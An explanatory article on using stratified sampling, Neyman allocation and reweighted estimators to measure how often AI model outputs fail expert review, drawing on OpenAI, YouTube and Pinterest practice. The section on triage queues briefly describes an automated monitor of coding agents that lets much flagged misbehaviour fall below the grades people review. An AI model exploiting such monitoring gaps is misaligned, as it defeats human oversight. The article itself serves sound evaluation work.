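# Stratified sampling by risk category for expert review of model outputs

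## Expert review of model outputs as a sampling problem

Stratified sampling by risk category is a way to choose which of an AI system's outputs human experts will review. A review team groups all the outputs from a given period by how likely they are to contain a serious error. The team reads a larger fraction of the riskier groups, then reweights the verdicts so that the results represent all the outputs. The method comes from survey statistics and is much older than language models. It suits them because a widely used system answers millions of requests a week and serious failures are rare. Here, an output is one response or one completed task, and a failure is an output that an expert, judging correctly, would mark as violating the stated standard.

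OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how often conversations with its chatbot touch on three sensitive subjects. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. The figures were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages for suicidal thoughts or plans, and 0.15% and 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users fall into more than one category. The technology newsletter Platformer applied the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and arrived at 560,000 people a week in the first category and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

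These are rates of sensitive conversations, and the model may handle most of them well. OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its own standard in these areas had become 65 to 80% less frequent than with the August version of the model, but it did not publish the failure rate itself.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part in the work, and the psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses. OpenAI took these from conversations it considered challenging. This choice makes sense because, at the October rates, 1,800 messages drawn at random would include on average about one with signs of suicidal thinking, and the chance of including any with signs of psychosis or mania would be about one in six. Hard cases are useful for comparing models, and the clinicians found 39 to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5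 than from the older GPT-4o. However, a sample of hard cases can't be used to estimate the share of all ChatGPT responses that fail, because that share also depends on how common hard conversations are and how often responses fail in easy ones. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71 to 77% of cases, so a single expert's verdict is somewhat uncertain.

OpenAI's later updates have not closed the gap between expert judgement and ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) reports that more than 260 mental health experts work with the company. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, or roughly four million for each expert. More than 80 licensed specialists helped to build the MentalHealthBench test set. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las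 respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that it consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations. The specialists wrote the marking criteria, a language model applied them, and the mix of topics does not match their real frequency in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) instead estimates how often the model fails in something close to ordinary use. OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would count as potential violations of its harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model. Experts did not check each label, and OpenAI warns of "sometimes significant biases" in these estimates.

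### Why experts cannot read everything

Other fields besides mental health have this shortage. A clinician has to judge whether advice on a drug dose is safe, a chemist whether a described procedure would work, a lawyer whether an answer misstates tenancy law, and a policy specialist whether a response breaks a rule with many exceptions. If one review takes ten minutes, a million outputs take about 167,000 hours, or a full working week for more than 4,000 reviewers. Even 2,000 reviews would take eight reviewers about a week.

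One alternative to relying only on experts is an automatic judge, a model that gives its own verdict instead of, or alongside, an expert's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, accepts that expert ratings are slow and expensive but objects to the usual procedure, in which developers check the judge's agreement with experts on a convenient set of examples and then stop using the experts. Agreement can vary a great deal within one task. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a response. Kim therefore keeps the expert's verdict as the quantity of interest, has experts read a sample of outputs, and uses the model's ratings as supporting information. Developers must still choose which outputs the experts read.

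### One week, one million outputs

A team might have a budget of 2,000 expert reviews for the 1,000,000 outputs a system produces in one week. Those outputs are the population, the full set the team wants to make a claim about. Before sampling, the team divides the population into three strata, which are non-overlapping groups that together include every output. Stratum A holds the outputs that a classifier flagged, stratum B holds unflagged outputs in high-stakes domains such as medicine and law, and stratum C holds everything else.

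| Stratum | Outputs | Stratum share | Failure rate | Failures | Standard deviation of a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged | 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 2,000 | 0.400 |
| B: unflagged, high-stakes | 90,000 | 9% | 1% | 900 | 0.099 |
| C: the rest | 900,000 | 90% | 0.02% | 180 | 0.014 |
| Whole population | 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.308% | 3,080 | 0.055 |

The numbers are invented. A real team would not know the failure rates and would be trying to find them out, but fixing them here lets us compare the results of any review method with the truth. The failure rate p is the number of failures divided by the number of outputs, which is 3,080 in 1,000,000, or 0.308%. Even among the flagged outputs, four in five are fine, which is normal for rare events. OpenAI compares its detection of unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate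 test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The simplest design is a simple random sample, which ignores the strata. With a sample of 2,000, every output has the same chance of selection, here 1 in 500, and the estimate of p is the share of failures among the reviewed outputs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average (Barnett, 2021, *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for). The estimate from any single sample can still be far from p.

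The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value over repeated samples, depends on how much the verdicts vary. If each verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average verdict is the failure rate p. A fraction p of the outputs are failures, which lie 1 − p from this average, and the rest lie p from it. The average squared distance is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). The standard deviation is its square root, √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.055 for the whole week. For a simple random sample of n outputs from a much larger population, the standard error equals the standard deviation divided by √n. With n = 2,000, it is 0.00124, or 0.124 percentage points.

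An error of an eighth of a percentage point is 40% of the 0.308% rate that the team wants to measure. The sample will contain 6.16 failures on average, and a count that small varies a lot by chance. In about one week in seven the reviewers will find three failures or fewer, and in about one in ten they will find ten or more. A team that found three one week and ten the next would report a rise from 0.15% to 0.50%, although the system had not changed.

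Reviewers spend most of their time on outputs that almost never contain failures. About 1,800 of the 2,000 reviews fall in stratum C, where the experts find 0.36 failures on average and, in roughly seven weeks out of ten, none at all. Stratum A receives about 20 reviews, which yield four failures, and stratum B receives 180, which yield 1.8.

A larger sample would reduce the error but require many more reviews. When p is small, the standard error divided by p is close to 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures found. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate therefore takes about 100 failures, and a simple random sample needs some 32,000 reviews to find that many, about sixteen times the budget. Large platforms do work on this scale. YouTube measures the share of video views that break its rules, and according to Barnett its trained reviewers assess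 about 4,000 sampled views a day, nearly 1.5 million a year. For the first quarter of 2021 the company put the rate at 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. YouTube also samples risky videos more heavily than their share of views. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, likewise has people label samples of views, but for the rarest violations it often finds too few to estimate a rate and publishes only an upper limit. Clinicians who took several months to review 1,800 responses could not review nearly as many as these platforms do.

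The team wants to use its 2,000 reviews to measure the failure rate, so that it can tell whether the system meets its standard and whether last month's change made it better or worse. It also wants to find failures, so that it can study and fix each one and perhaps help the user affected. Barnett says explicitly that the YouTube figure serves measurement, since it gives the approximate number of violating views but cannot identify any outside the sample. The simple random sample serves both aims badly. Its estimate of the rate has an error of 40%, and it finds about six of the 3,080 failures. Moving reviews from C to A and B improves both results at first, but the two aims conflict once the team moves enough of them.

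### Strata compared with clusters, filters and triage queues

A stratified design sets a quota of reviews for each stratum and draws that many outputs from it at random. If stratum A gets a quota of 500, each of its 10,000 outputs has a 5% chance of selection, and the experts will find about 100 failures there instead of four. Barnett shows the effect on precision with a poll of 200 people. In his example, 90% of the population belong to a group in which 5% support a policy, and the other 10% belong to a group in which half do. A simple random sample has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Quotas of 180 and 20, proportional to the groups' sizes, cut the margin to 3.6 points, and quotas of 160 and 40 cut it to 3.4.

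The strata together have to cover the whole population, including outputs the team knows little about. YouTube, for example, sorts views by a classifier's score for the video and puts views of unscored videos, such as those uploaded shortly before the sampling, in a separate stratum. Without that stratum, the estimate would cover only views of scored videos.

Clusters, like strata, divide a population into groups, but reviewers read outputs from only some clusters, whereas they read some from every stratum. A team that picks 100 users at random and reads everything the system wrote to them has drawn a cluster sample, in which those 100 users represent all the rest. Strata work best when the outputs inside each one are similar and the strata differ from each other, while clusters work best when each is a small copy of the whole population. Conversations make poor clusters because a model that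 has misread a user's situation in one reply will often misread it in the next, so ten replies from one conversation carry less information than ten replies from ten conversations. Meta gives an example of stratified sampling in which people see a type of violation more often in Groups than in the main Feed. The company would then sample views in Groups at a higher rate while still sampling the Feed.

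A filter excludes some outputs from review entirely. If the team had read only what the classifier flagged, it would have reviewed the outputs where failures are most common, but it could not have seen any of the 1,080 failures in strata B and C, more than a third of the total. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because no reviewed output represents the ones the filter discarded. Test sets of difficult conversations have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that error rates on the company's own benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic".

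Triage queues are the easiest to mistake for stratified review, because both send experts to the risky cases first. In a triage queue, a classifier ranks outputs by urgency and reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. OpenAI describes a similar system for its internal coding agents. An automated monitor grades each transcript from 0 to 4 for the severity of any misbehaviour, and people mainly review those graded 3 or 4. To test how well the monitor would grade unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, the company removed known categories from its instructions. Of the transcripts graded 3 under the full instructions, 95% would still have received at least a 2, but fewer than half would have received a 3, so most would have fallen below the grades that people mainly review. OpenAI is developing further stages to bring unusual cases with low grades to reviewers.

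Such a queue may be the right way to catch urgent cases quickly, but it does not support an estimate of the failure rate, because nobody knows what chance a transcript graded 1 or 2 had of being read. In a stratified sample, the team sets each output's chance of being read before the first review. That chance is the stratum's quota divided by its size, and it is above zero for every output. Kim likewise bases the validity of her estimates on the fact that the investigator controls the selection probabilities and therefore knows them, however poor the automatic judge turns out to be.

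## Turning an uneven sample into an estimate of the whole

The team can correct for its uneven sample because it knows every output's chance of selection. Suppose it uses Jerzy Neyman's allocation rule to divide its 2,000 reviews into 312 in stratum A, 697 in B and 991 in C. The experts find 62 failures in A, 7 in B and none in C. That is 69 failures in 2,000 reviews, or 3.45%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.308%.

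The raw share is too high because the team read one in 32 of the flagged outputs and only one in 908 of those in C. *Sampling with Unequal Probabilities* (Berger and Tillé, 2009) shows that the bias of an unweighted average is proportional to the covariance between the quantity measured and the chance of selection. The team could ignore the uneven sampling if the two were unrelated, but stratifying by risk deliberately relates them.

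### The stratified estimate and its error

The stratified estimate averages the failure rates found in the strata, counting each stratum by its share of the population. Let N be the number of outputs in the population, N_h the number in stratum h, W_h = N_h/N the stratum share, n_h the quota and x_h the number of failures found. The estimate is then

p̂ = Σ W_h × (x_h / n_h),

where the sum runs over all strata. In the example it is 0.01 × 62/312 + 0.09 × 7/697 + 0.90 × 0/991 = 0.00289, or 0.289%.

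Since W_h is N_h/N, the same sum can take another form:

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ (N_h / n_h) × x_h.

The ratio N_h/n_h is the sampling weight, the number of outputs in the population that one reviewed output represents. To estimate the failure rate across the population, the team can add up the weights of the failures it found and divide by N.

| Stratum | Reviews | Sampling weight | Failures found | Failures they stand for |
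|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flagged | 312 | 32 | 62 | 1,987 |
| B: unflagged, high-stakes | 697 | 129 | 7 | 904 |
| C: the rest | 991 | 908 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | | 69 | 2,891 |

The true number of failures is 3,080, and nearly all of the gap comes from the 180 failures in C, none of which an expert reviewed. With 991 reviews in C, the sample includes none of them in about 82% of weeks. Each sampled failure from C adds 908 to the estimated total, so one would have raised this week's estimate from 0.289% to 0.380%. The estimate is therefore a little low in most weeks and clearly too high in some.

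These errors average to zero over repeated samples. Stratum h contains N_h p_h failures, where p_h is its true failure rate, and each failure has a chance n_h/N_h of being selected. The sample is therefore expected to contain n_h p_h failures from that stratum, so the sampled rate x_h/n_h equals p_h on average. Multiplying these rates by the stratum shares W_h and adding them gives an average estimate of Σ W_h p_h, which is the overall failure rate p. This holds however well the strata separate risky outputs from safe ones, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

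The argument holds only if reviewers read at least one output in every stratum and the team fixes the quotas before seeing the verdicts. Suppose reviewers stopped reading stratum A at their first failure and reported one failure out of the number of outputs they had read. The reported rate would average 40%, twice the true rate, because a failure that by chance comes early produces a very high figure and nothing offsets it.

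For the variance, the team draws from each stratum separately, so the errors are independent and their variances add. A sampled rate based on n_h reviews has variance S_h²/n_h, where S_h is the standard deviation of verdicts within the stratum, and multiplying a rate by W_h multiplies its variance by W_h². Hence

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

The three terms are 0.51, 1.15 and 1.63 in units of 10⁻⁷. The square root of their sum is a standard error of 0.057 percentage points, against 0.124 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 9,300 reviews to match that. Half of the variance comes from stratum C, which holds only 6% of the failures. These figures use the example's true standard deviations. A real team has to estimate them from the verdicts, and if reviewers find no failures in a stratum, the resulting interval will be misleadingly narrow.

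The formula also ignores that reviewers never draw the same output twice, so reviewing a large share of a stratum reduces the uncertainty further. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the exact version, which multiplies each term by the finite-population correction, 1 − n_h/N_h. For stratum A this is 0.969, and across all three strata the correction lowers the standard error only from 0.0574 to 0.0572 points. Reviewing a tenth of a stratum cuts that stratum's standard error by only 5%. The correction matters when a stratum is small. If the classifier had flagged 400 outputs instead of 10,000, reviewing 312 of them would remove 78% of A's variance, and reviewing all 400 would remove the rest. But the correction applies only to claims about that week's outputs. A team that wants to know whether last month's change improved the system is treating the week as a sample of the system's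 general behavior, and should leave the correction out.

### When every output has its own chance of selection

In stratified sampling, every output in a stratum has the same chance of selection. A team could instead give each output its own selection probability, π, that rises smoothly with a classifier's risk score. Montaquila and Kalton show in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that the output's weight, w, must then be 1/π. An output contributes w if it is sampled and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes πw. For each output to count exactly once on average, πw must equal 1.

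Adding up 1/π over the failures found gives an unbiased estimate of the total number of failures, as long as no π is zero. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Horvitz and Thompson published it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (1952), though Berger and Tillé also credit a 1951 paper by Narain. The stratified estimate is the special case in which π is n_h/N_h.

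The older Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, from 1943, covers sampling with replacement, in which the team makes m separate draws and may pick the same output more than once. Each output has a probability q of being picked on each draw, and these probabilities add up to 1 over the population. The estimator counts each failure as 1/q each time it is drawn, then divides the total by m. A failure with a 1 in 100,000 chance on each of 2,000 draws therefore adds 100,000/2,000 = 50 failures to the estimate each time it is drawn. With these quotas, the choice between the two methods makes little difference, because drawing with replacement would produce only about eight repeats in 2,000 reviews.

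*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu) describes YouTube's use of the with-replacement form, with draw probabilities that depend on a classifier's score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which draws each item with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps every item's chance above zero, and items without a score receive a typical one. A language model labels the sampled items and experts check its work, but the sampling theory is the same whether a model or an expert assigns the labels.

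When each output has its own probability of review, a single verdict can distort the estimate, a risk that a few broad strata largely avoid. If an output with a very low score has a 1 in 50,000 chance of review, and it is reviewed and found to be a failure, it adds 50,000 failures to the estimate, or five percentage points. Berger and Tillé retell an example by the statistician Debabrata Basu, in which a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. He gives Dumbo, an elephant of average size, a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a 1 in 4,900 chance. Dumbo is selected, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator multiplies his weight by 100/99, so the estimate for the whole herd is barely more than the weight of one elephant. Any other elephant would have produced an estimate of 4,900 times its own weight. The estimator is unbiased but useless here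 because the chances of selection are unrelated to the elephants' weights.

The Hájek estimator fixes this by dividing by the actual sum of the sampling weights, rather than relying on that sum being right on average. It gives the sensible answer of fifty times Dumbo's weight, but it is only approximately unbiased. In a stratified sample with every review completed, the weights add up to exactly N, so the two estimators agree.

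### Rates per output, per user and per view

So far, the estimate has counted each output once. Suppose that the million outputs went to 100,000 people. Half went to 1,000 heavy users, about 500 each, and 0.1% of those failed. The other half went to the remaining 99,000 people, about five each, and 0.516% of those failed. The failure rate per output is still 0.308%, but if each person counts equally, the average is 0.512%, because nearly everyone is a light user. A team could accurately report 0.308% even though most of its users had a noticeably higher failure rate.

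The team can estimate the failure rate per user without further reviews. It divides each failure's sampling weight by the number of outputs that the same user received that week, adds up the results and divides by the number of users. This rate differs from the share of users who met at least one failure, which is at most 3.08% here and lower if some users met several. A sample of scattered single outputs can't determine that share, because it depends on how failures cluster within users. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users showing signs of suicidal thoughts is the same kind of share, which helps explain why it is three times the corresponding figure for messages.

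Views matter when many people read the same output, as when a search engine shows one generated summary to everyone who types a common query. Dobi and colleagues define the rate per view as the views of violating items divided by all views, since an item may be "posted once but receive many impressions, or none". If one of the week's failures had 10,000 readers and the other 999,999 outputs had one each, the rate per view would be about 1.3%, four times the rate per output. The sample of 2,000 would very probably miss that failure. If it came from stratum A and the experts read it, it would count as 320,000 failing views. A team that cares about views should therefore make outputs with more views more likely to be selected, as Pinterest does.

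The rate per output describes how reliable the system is each time it answers. The rate per user describes the average person's experience, and the rate per view measures public exposure. A change to the product can lower one of these rates and raise another, so a published rate should include its denominator.

### Rates for groups that cut across the strata

The team may also want a failure rate for a group that it did not use as a stratum, such as outputs in Spanish, which occur in A, B and C. To estimate this rate, the team keeps the same sampling weights but sums only over Spanish outputs. Suppose 12 of the 62 failures in A and 2 of the 7 in B were in Spanish. They represent 12 × 32 + 2 × 129, or about 643 failures. If the logs show that the system wrote 100,000 outputs in Spanish, the estimated failure rate is 0.64%.

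Sometimes the team doesn't know how many outputs are in a group, for example when only a reviewer can tell that a user is asking on behalf of a child. The team then estimates the denominator from the sample as well, by adding up the weights of all the reviewed outputs in the group. With 45 Spanish outputs reviewed in A, 80 in B and 95 in C, the weights add up to about 98,000 and the estimated failure rate is 0.66%. The unweighted rate, 14 failures in 220 reviews, would be 6.4%.

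Pinterest uses both versions to calculate rates by country, age of content and part of the app from a single daily sample. The number of failures sampled in each group limits how precise its rate can be. The two failures in B account for 40% of the Spanish estimate, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a fifth.

### Missing reviews and post-stratification

Experts rarely finish every review by the day of the report. If they start with the flagged outputs, which is sensible when a failure may need urgent action, most of the unfinished reviews will be of low-risk outputs. Suppose by Friday they have completed all 312 reviews in A, but only 350 of 697 in B and 250 of 991 in C.

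Keeping the original weights treats every missing verdict as a pass, so the estimate averages 0.250% instead of 0.308%. Multiplying that estimate by 2,000/912 to account for the missing reviews makes the error worse, raising the average to 0.548%. This happens because the completed reviews over-represent stratum A, and the scaling inflates A's failures to make up for reviews missing from B and C.

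Post-stratification instead divides the failures in each stratum by the number of reviews actually completed there. The weights become 10,000/312 = 32 in A, 90,000/350 = 257 in B and 900,000/250 = 3,600 in C. The average estimate returns to 0.308%, though the standard error rises from 0.057 to 0.096 percentage points. Liu recommends the method for YouTube's measurements because it corrects the average. It also removes a source of noise when the team draws outputs individually by score, because the number drawn from each stratum then varies by chance and the divisor changes with it.

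The correction assumes that verdicts are what statisticians call missing at random. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting surveys, describes this as the response mechanism being independent of the responses "conditional on the auxiliary data". Here, failures must be as likely as passes to have a verdict by Friday within each stratum, but that likelihood can differ between strata.

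Expert review often breaks this assumption, because a pass may take one reader five minutes while a suspected failure goes to a second reader and perhaps to a lawyer. Of the 312 outputs in A, 62 are failures and 250 are not. If 90% of the passes but only half of the failures have a verdict by Friday, the team sees 31 failures in 256 completed reviews, a rate of 12.1% instead of 19.9%. Post-stratification can't correct this error, since the late failures and the late passes share a stratum. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing.

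More data doesn't help either. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* polled 10 million Americans and used about 2.4 million replies to predict that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who won by a wide margin. *balance* reports research suggesting that the main cause of the error was nonresponse, since people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return their ballots.

A team that cannot wait for late reviews can calculate the lowest and highest failure rates they could produce. In stratum A, the rate is 9.9% if all 56 missing verdicts are counted as passes and 27.9% if they are all counted as failures. In stratum C, the low-risk stratum, the range is almost too wide to be useful. Even if 986 reviews were complete and only five were missing, counting those five as failures would add about 4,500 failures to the estimate, more than the true total in the population. Following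 up on late reviews in this stratum is therefore more important than its low risk suggests. An automatic judge could supply provisional verdicts for them, but only if the estimate is corrected for the judge's errors, measured against expert verdicts.

### Effective sample size

Large and unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. A common summary of the damage is the effective sample size due to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

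n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the sampling weight of reviewed output i. If all the weights are equal, n_eff equals the number of reviews. If one weight dwarfs the others, it falls towards 1. For the 2,000 reviews in the example it is 1,206, which suggests that the uneven quotas wasted almost 800 reviews. In fact the sample is as precise as a simple random sample of 9,300.

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives the formula by assuming that every observation has the same variance whatever its weight, and then questions whether the weights can be treated as fixed, since observations and weights are linked. Stratified review deliberately breaks the equal-variance assumption. The outputs with large weights are in C, where almost every verdict is a pass, so the large weights mostly multiply zeros. Because Kish's measure depends only on the weights, it would rank the simple random sample,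 with its effective size of 2,000, above a design with less than half its standard error.

Owen gives a more extreme example, estimating the probability, about 3 in 100,000, that a simulated software project takes more than 70 days. Sampling long delays more often and reweighting them gave an effective sample size of only 7,470 from 200,000 simulations, yet cut the variance about 1,200-fold. Liu reports a smaller gain from real reviews at YouTube, where a weighted design more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

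The measure is still useful as a warning. In an earlier attempt at the same problem, Owen lengthened every task in the project and got an effective size of 4.9 from 10,000 simulations, with one observation carrying 43% of the weight, which is more than any estimate should place on one case. To guard against this, when Dobi and colleagues set up sampling for a new policy, they raise the expected number of violations in the sample as far as they can while keeping Kish's effective size above a floor. They describe the count of violations as "the binding quantity for rare policies".

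## Neyman allocation of the review budget

The quotas of 312, 697 and 991 give the smallest standard error that the team can get from 2,000 reviews in these three strata. The finite-population correction lowers the variance by the same amount whatever the quotas, so the team can ignore it here and minimise

V = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h,

while keeping the sum of the quotas at n = 2,000.

Raising one quota from n_h to n_h + 1 lowers V by W_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)). Suppose the team starts from proportional allocation, which sets quotas in proportion to stratum shares and gives A 20 reviews, B 180 and C 1,800. An extra review in A would lower V about 760 times as much as losing one in C would raise it, so the team should move a review from C to A, and go on moving reviews until no move helps. For quotas in the hundreds, one more review lowers V by very nearly (W_h S_h / n_h)². Moves therefore stop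 helping when W_h S_h / n_h has the same value, k, in every stratum. Then n_h = W_h S_h / k, and because the quotas add up to n, k must equal Σ W_i S_i / n. The result is Neyman allocation:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_i S_i.

In the example, W_h S_h is 0.00400 in stratum A, 0.00895 in B and 0.01273 in C, for a total of 0.02568. Stratum A therefore gets 15.6% of the reviews, B 34.9% and C 49.6%. With these quotas, V = (Σ W_h S_h)² / n.

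Moving one review at a time does not prove that no very different set of quotas would do better. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, settled this by splitting the variance into three terms. Writing S̄ for Σ W_h S_h, and again leaving out the finite-population correction, his identity is

V = (1/n) Σ W_h S_h² − (1/n) Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)² + Σ n_h (W_h S_h / n_h − S̄ / n)².

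Only the last term depends on how the team divides the reviews. It is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when every n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. The first term is the variance under proportional allocation, and the middle term is the largest reduction in that variance that unequal quotas can achieve.

The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow, also spelled Chuprov, had published the rule in the journal *Metron* in 1923. Seneta, in *Chuprov, Aleksander Aleksandrovich*, says he derived it from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which here gives V × n ≥ (Σ W_h S_h)². Lusinchi (2020), in *Chuprov and Neyman*, says a statistician noticed the earlier result in 1950 and wrote to Neyman, who published a "Recognition of priority" in 1952. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, point out that Leon Isserlis, who had accused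 Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's other work, missed this omission when he discussed the 1934 paper. They think Neyman's version was more influential because it was useful for real surveys, while Tschuprow's papers were abstract and formal.

### What the strata gain and what the quotas gain

The variance of a single verdict in a simple random sample, p(1 − p), has a part within strata and a part between them:

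p(1 − p) = Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (p_h − p)².

Proportional quotas remove the second part, because the sample then always contains the right share of each stratum. Neyman's middle term is the amount of the first part that unequal quotas can also remove.

| Source of variance | Variance per review (× 10⁻³) | Share | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates differ between strata | 0.400 | 13.0% | Proportional quotas |
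| Standard deviations differ between strata | 2.011 | 65.5% | Neyman quotas |
| Remainder | 0.660 | 21.5% | More reviews |
| Simple random sample | 3.071 | 100% | |

With 2,000 reviews, proportional quotas lower the standard error only from 0.124 percentage points under simple random sampling to 0.116. Simple random sampling would need about 2,300 reviews to match that precision, and about 9,300 to match Neyman quotas.

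The first gain is small because most outputs pass even in the flagged stratum. If each of the 3,080 failures is assigned the failure rate of its stratum, the average is 13.3%. The between-strata share of the variance is almost the same, at exactly (13.3% − p)/(1 − p). Proportional allocation would therefore help a great deal only if most failures lay in strata where most outputs fail, and few classifiers for rare events are that precise.

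Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend starting with proportional quotas in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They tested sampling methods on existing human judgments, mostly about which of two responses people preferred, and grouped the responses by an automatic judge's score. Preferences are much more evenly split than serious failures. In three equal strata with rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, the standard deviations are 0.46, 0.50 and 0.46, so proportional quotas remove 11% of the variance and Neyman quotas only another 0.2%. In the review team's strata, by contrast, the standard deviations differ by a factor of 28.

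Their warning about unequal quotas does apply to rare failures. In some of their tests, unequal quotas increased the error because the judge was confident about responses on which human verdicts varied, so those responses received too few labels. Neyman also warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional allocation, which he considered the best general advice when nothing is known about the variances. A review team needs at least rough estimates of S_h, from earlier weeks or a pilot, before it departs far from proportional quotas.

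### Why the safest stratum gets half the reviews

Neyman allocation reviews a larger fraction of stratum A, the riskiest, than of the others, but it gives stratum C about three times as many reviews as A. This is because C is 90 times as large as A, while its standard deviation is only 28 times smaller. The standard deviation of a rare failure is close to the square root of its rate, so a thousandfold difference in risk changes the sampling fraction only about thirtyfold. C would get fewer reviews than A only if its failure rate were under about 1 in 50,000, or 18 failures in the whole stratum.

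A team might instead set quotas in proportion to the number of failures in each stratum, which would give A 1,299 reviews, B 584 and C 117. Substituting these quotas into V gives exactly p(1 − p)/n, the variance of a simple random sample. The team would find about 266 failures, compared with six in a simple random sample, but its estimate of the overall rate would be no more precise. The extra reviews in A improve an estimate of A's failure rate that was already fairly good, while each failure found in C now represents almost 7,700 others.

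Very high failure rates also reduce the need for reviews. The standard deviation √(p(1 − p)) is largest at p = 0.5 and is the same at 95% as at 5%. If 99% of the outputs flagged by a classifier were failures, the flagged stratum would need the same sampling fraction as stratum B, where the failure rate is 1%.

In a survey of the Polish working class, Neyman advised against always leaving out low-rate strata. Workers might make up 60% of the people in some districts and only 5% in others, and he agreed that it would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of both. But the 5% districts might contain as many workers in total, and those workers' families might live differently. Stratum C has fewer failures than A, but the classifier and the domain rules both missed them, so they may well be of a different kind.

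The team does not need to match the optimum exactly. Equal quotas of about 667 give a standard error of 0.062 points, only 8% above the minimum. Quotas halfway between proportional and Neyman, about 166, 439 and 1,396, give 0.063. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a study of such mixtures for business surveys, describes the halfway point as the usual choice and proves that there is a flat region around the best mixture. A review team that distrusts its estimates of S_h can move part of the way back towards proportional quotas with little loss of precision.

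### Reviews that cost more and failures that matter more

So far every review has cost the same. Let c_h be the cost of one review in stratum h, so that the team now has to keep Σ c_h n_h within its budget. The best quotas give the same reduction in variance per unit of money in every stratum. That reduction is close to W_h² S_h² / (n_h² c_h), which leads to

n_h proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h.

Statistics Poland's *Neyman allocation*, an official definition, includes this square-root rule, and Morikawa and colleagues derive it for model evaluation.

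Suppose a review in B needs a specialist doctor or lawyer and costs four times as much as one in A or C. With a budget that would pay for 2,000 ordinary reviews, the quotas become about 231 for A, 259 for B and 735 for C. The higher cost halves B's quota relative to the other two, and all three fall because the budget pays for fewer reviews in total. The standard error is 0.077 points. Under the original proportions, the team could afford only 978 reviews, and the error would be 0.082 points. Accounting for cost lowers the standard error by about 6%, and a team with only approximate cost figures will still get most of that improvement.

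Severity weights have a much larger effect. A severity weight, v_h, is how much a failure in stratum h counts relative to failures in other strata. With these weights, the team estimates Σ W_h v_h p_h instead of the plain failure rate. Multiplying a verdict by v_h also multiplies its standard deviation by v_h, so the quotas become proportional to W_h v_h S_h. If failures in B count ten times as much as the others, the quotas are about 75, 1,685 and 240.

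| Severity weight in B | Quota in A | Quota in B | Quota in C | Standard error of the plain failure rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 697 | 991 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 231 | 1,034 | 735 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 130 | 1,456 | 414 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 75 | 1,685 | 240 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 9 | 1,963 | 28 | 0.276 |

The severity weight enters the formula without a square root, so doubling it shifts the quotas about as much as quadrupling the failure rate would. But the weight is also the least objective number in the calculation. Failure rates and costs can be checked against data, but no sample will show whether a wrong dose is ten or fifty times as bad as a wrong notice period.

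The people responsible for the standard must therefore set the weights, with advice from clinicians, lawyers and others who know the consequences. Survey statisticians leave similar choices to whoever designs the survey. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* (Keto and Pahkinen, 2017) describes an allocation with one weight for the "inferential priority" of each area and another for that of the national total. A review team should choose its weights before it sees the verdicts and publish them with the result, because changing the weights can turn an apparent improvement into a decline.

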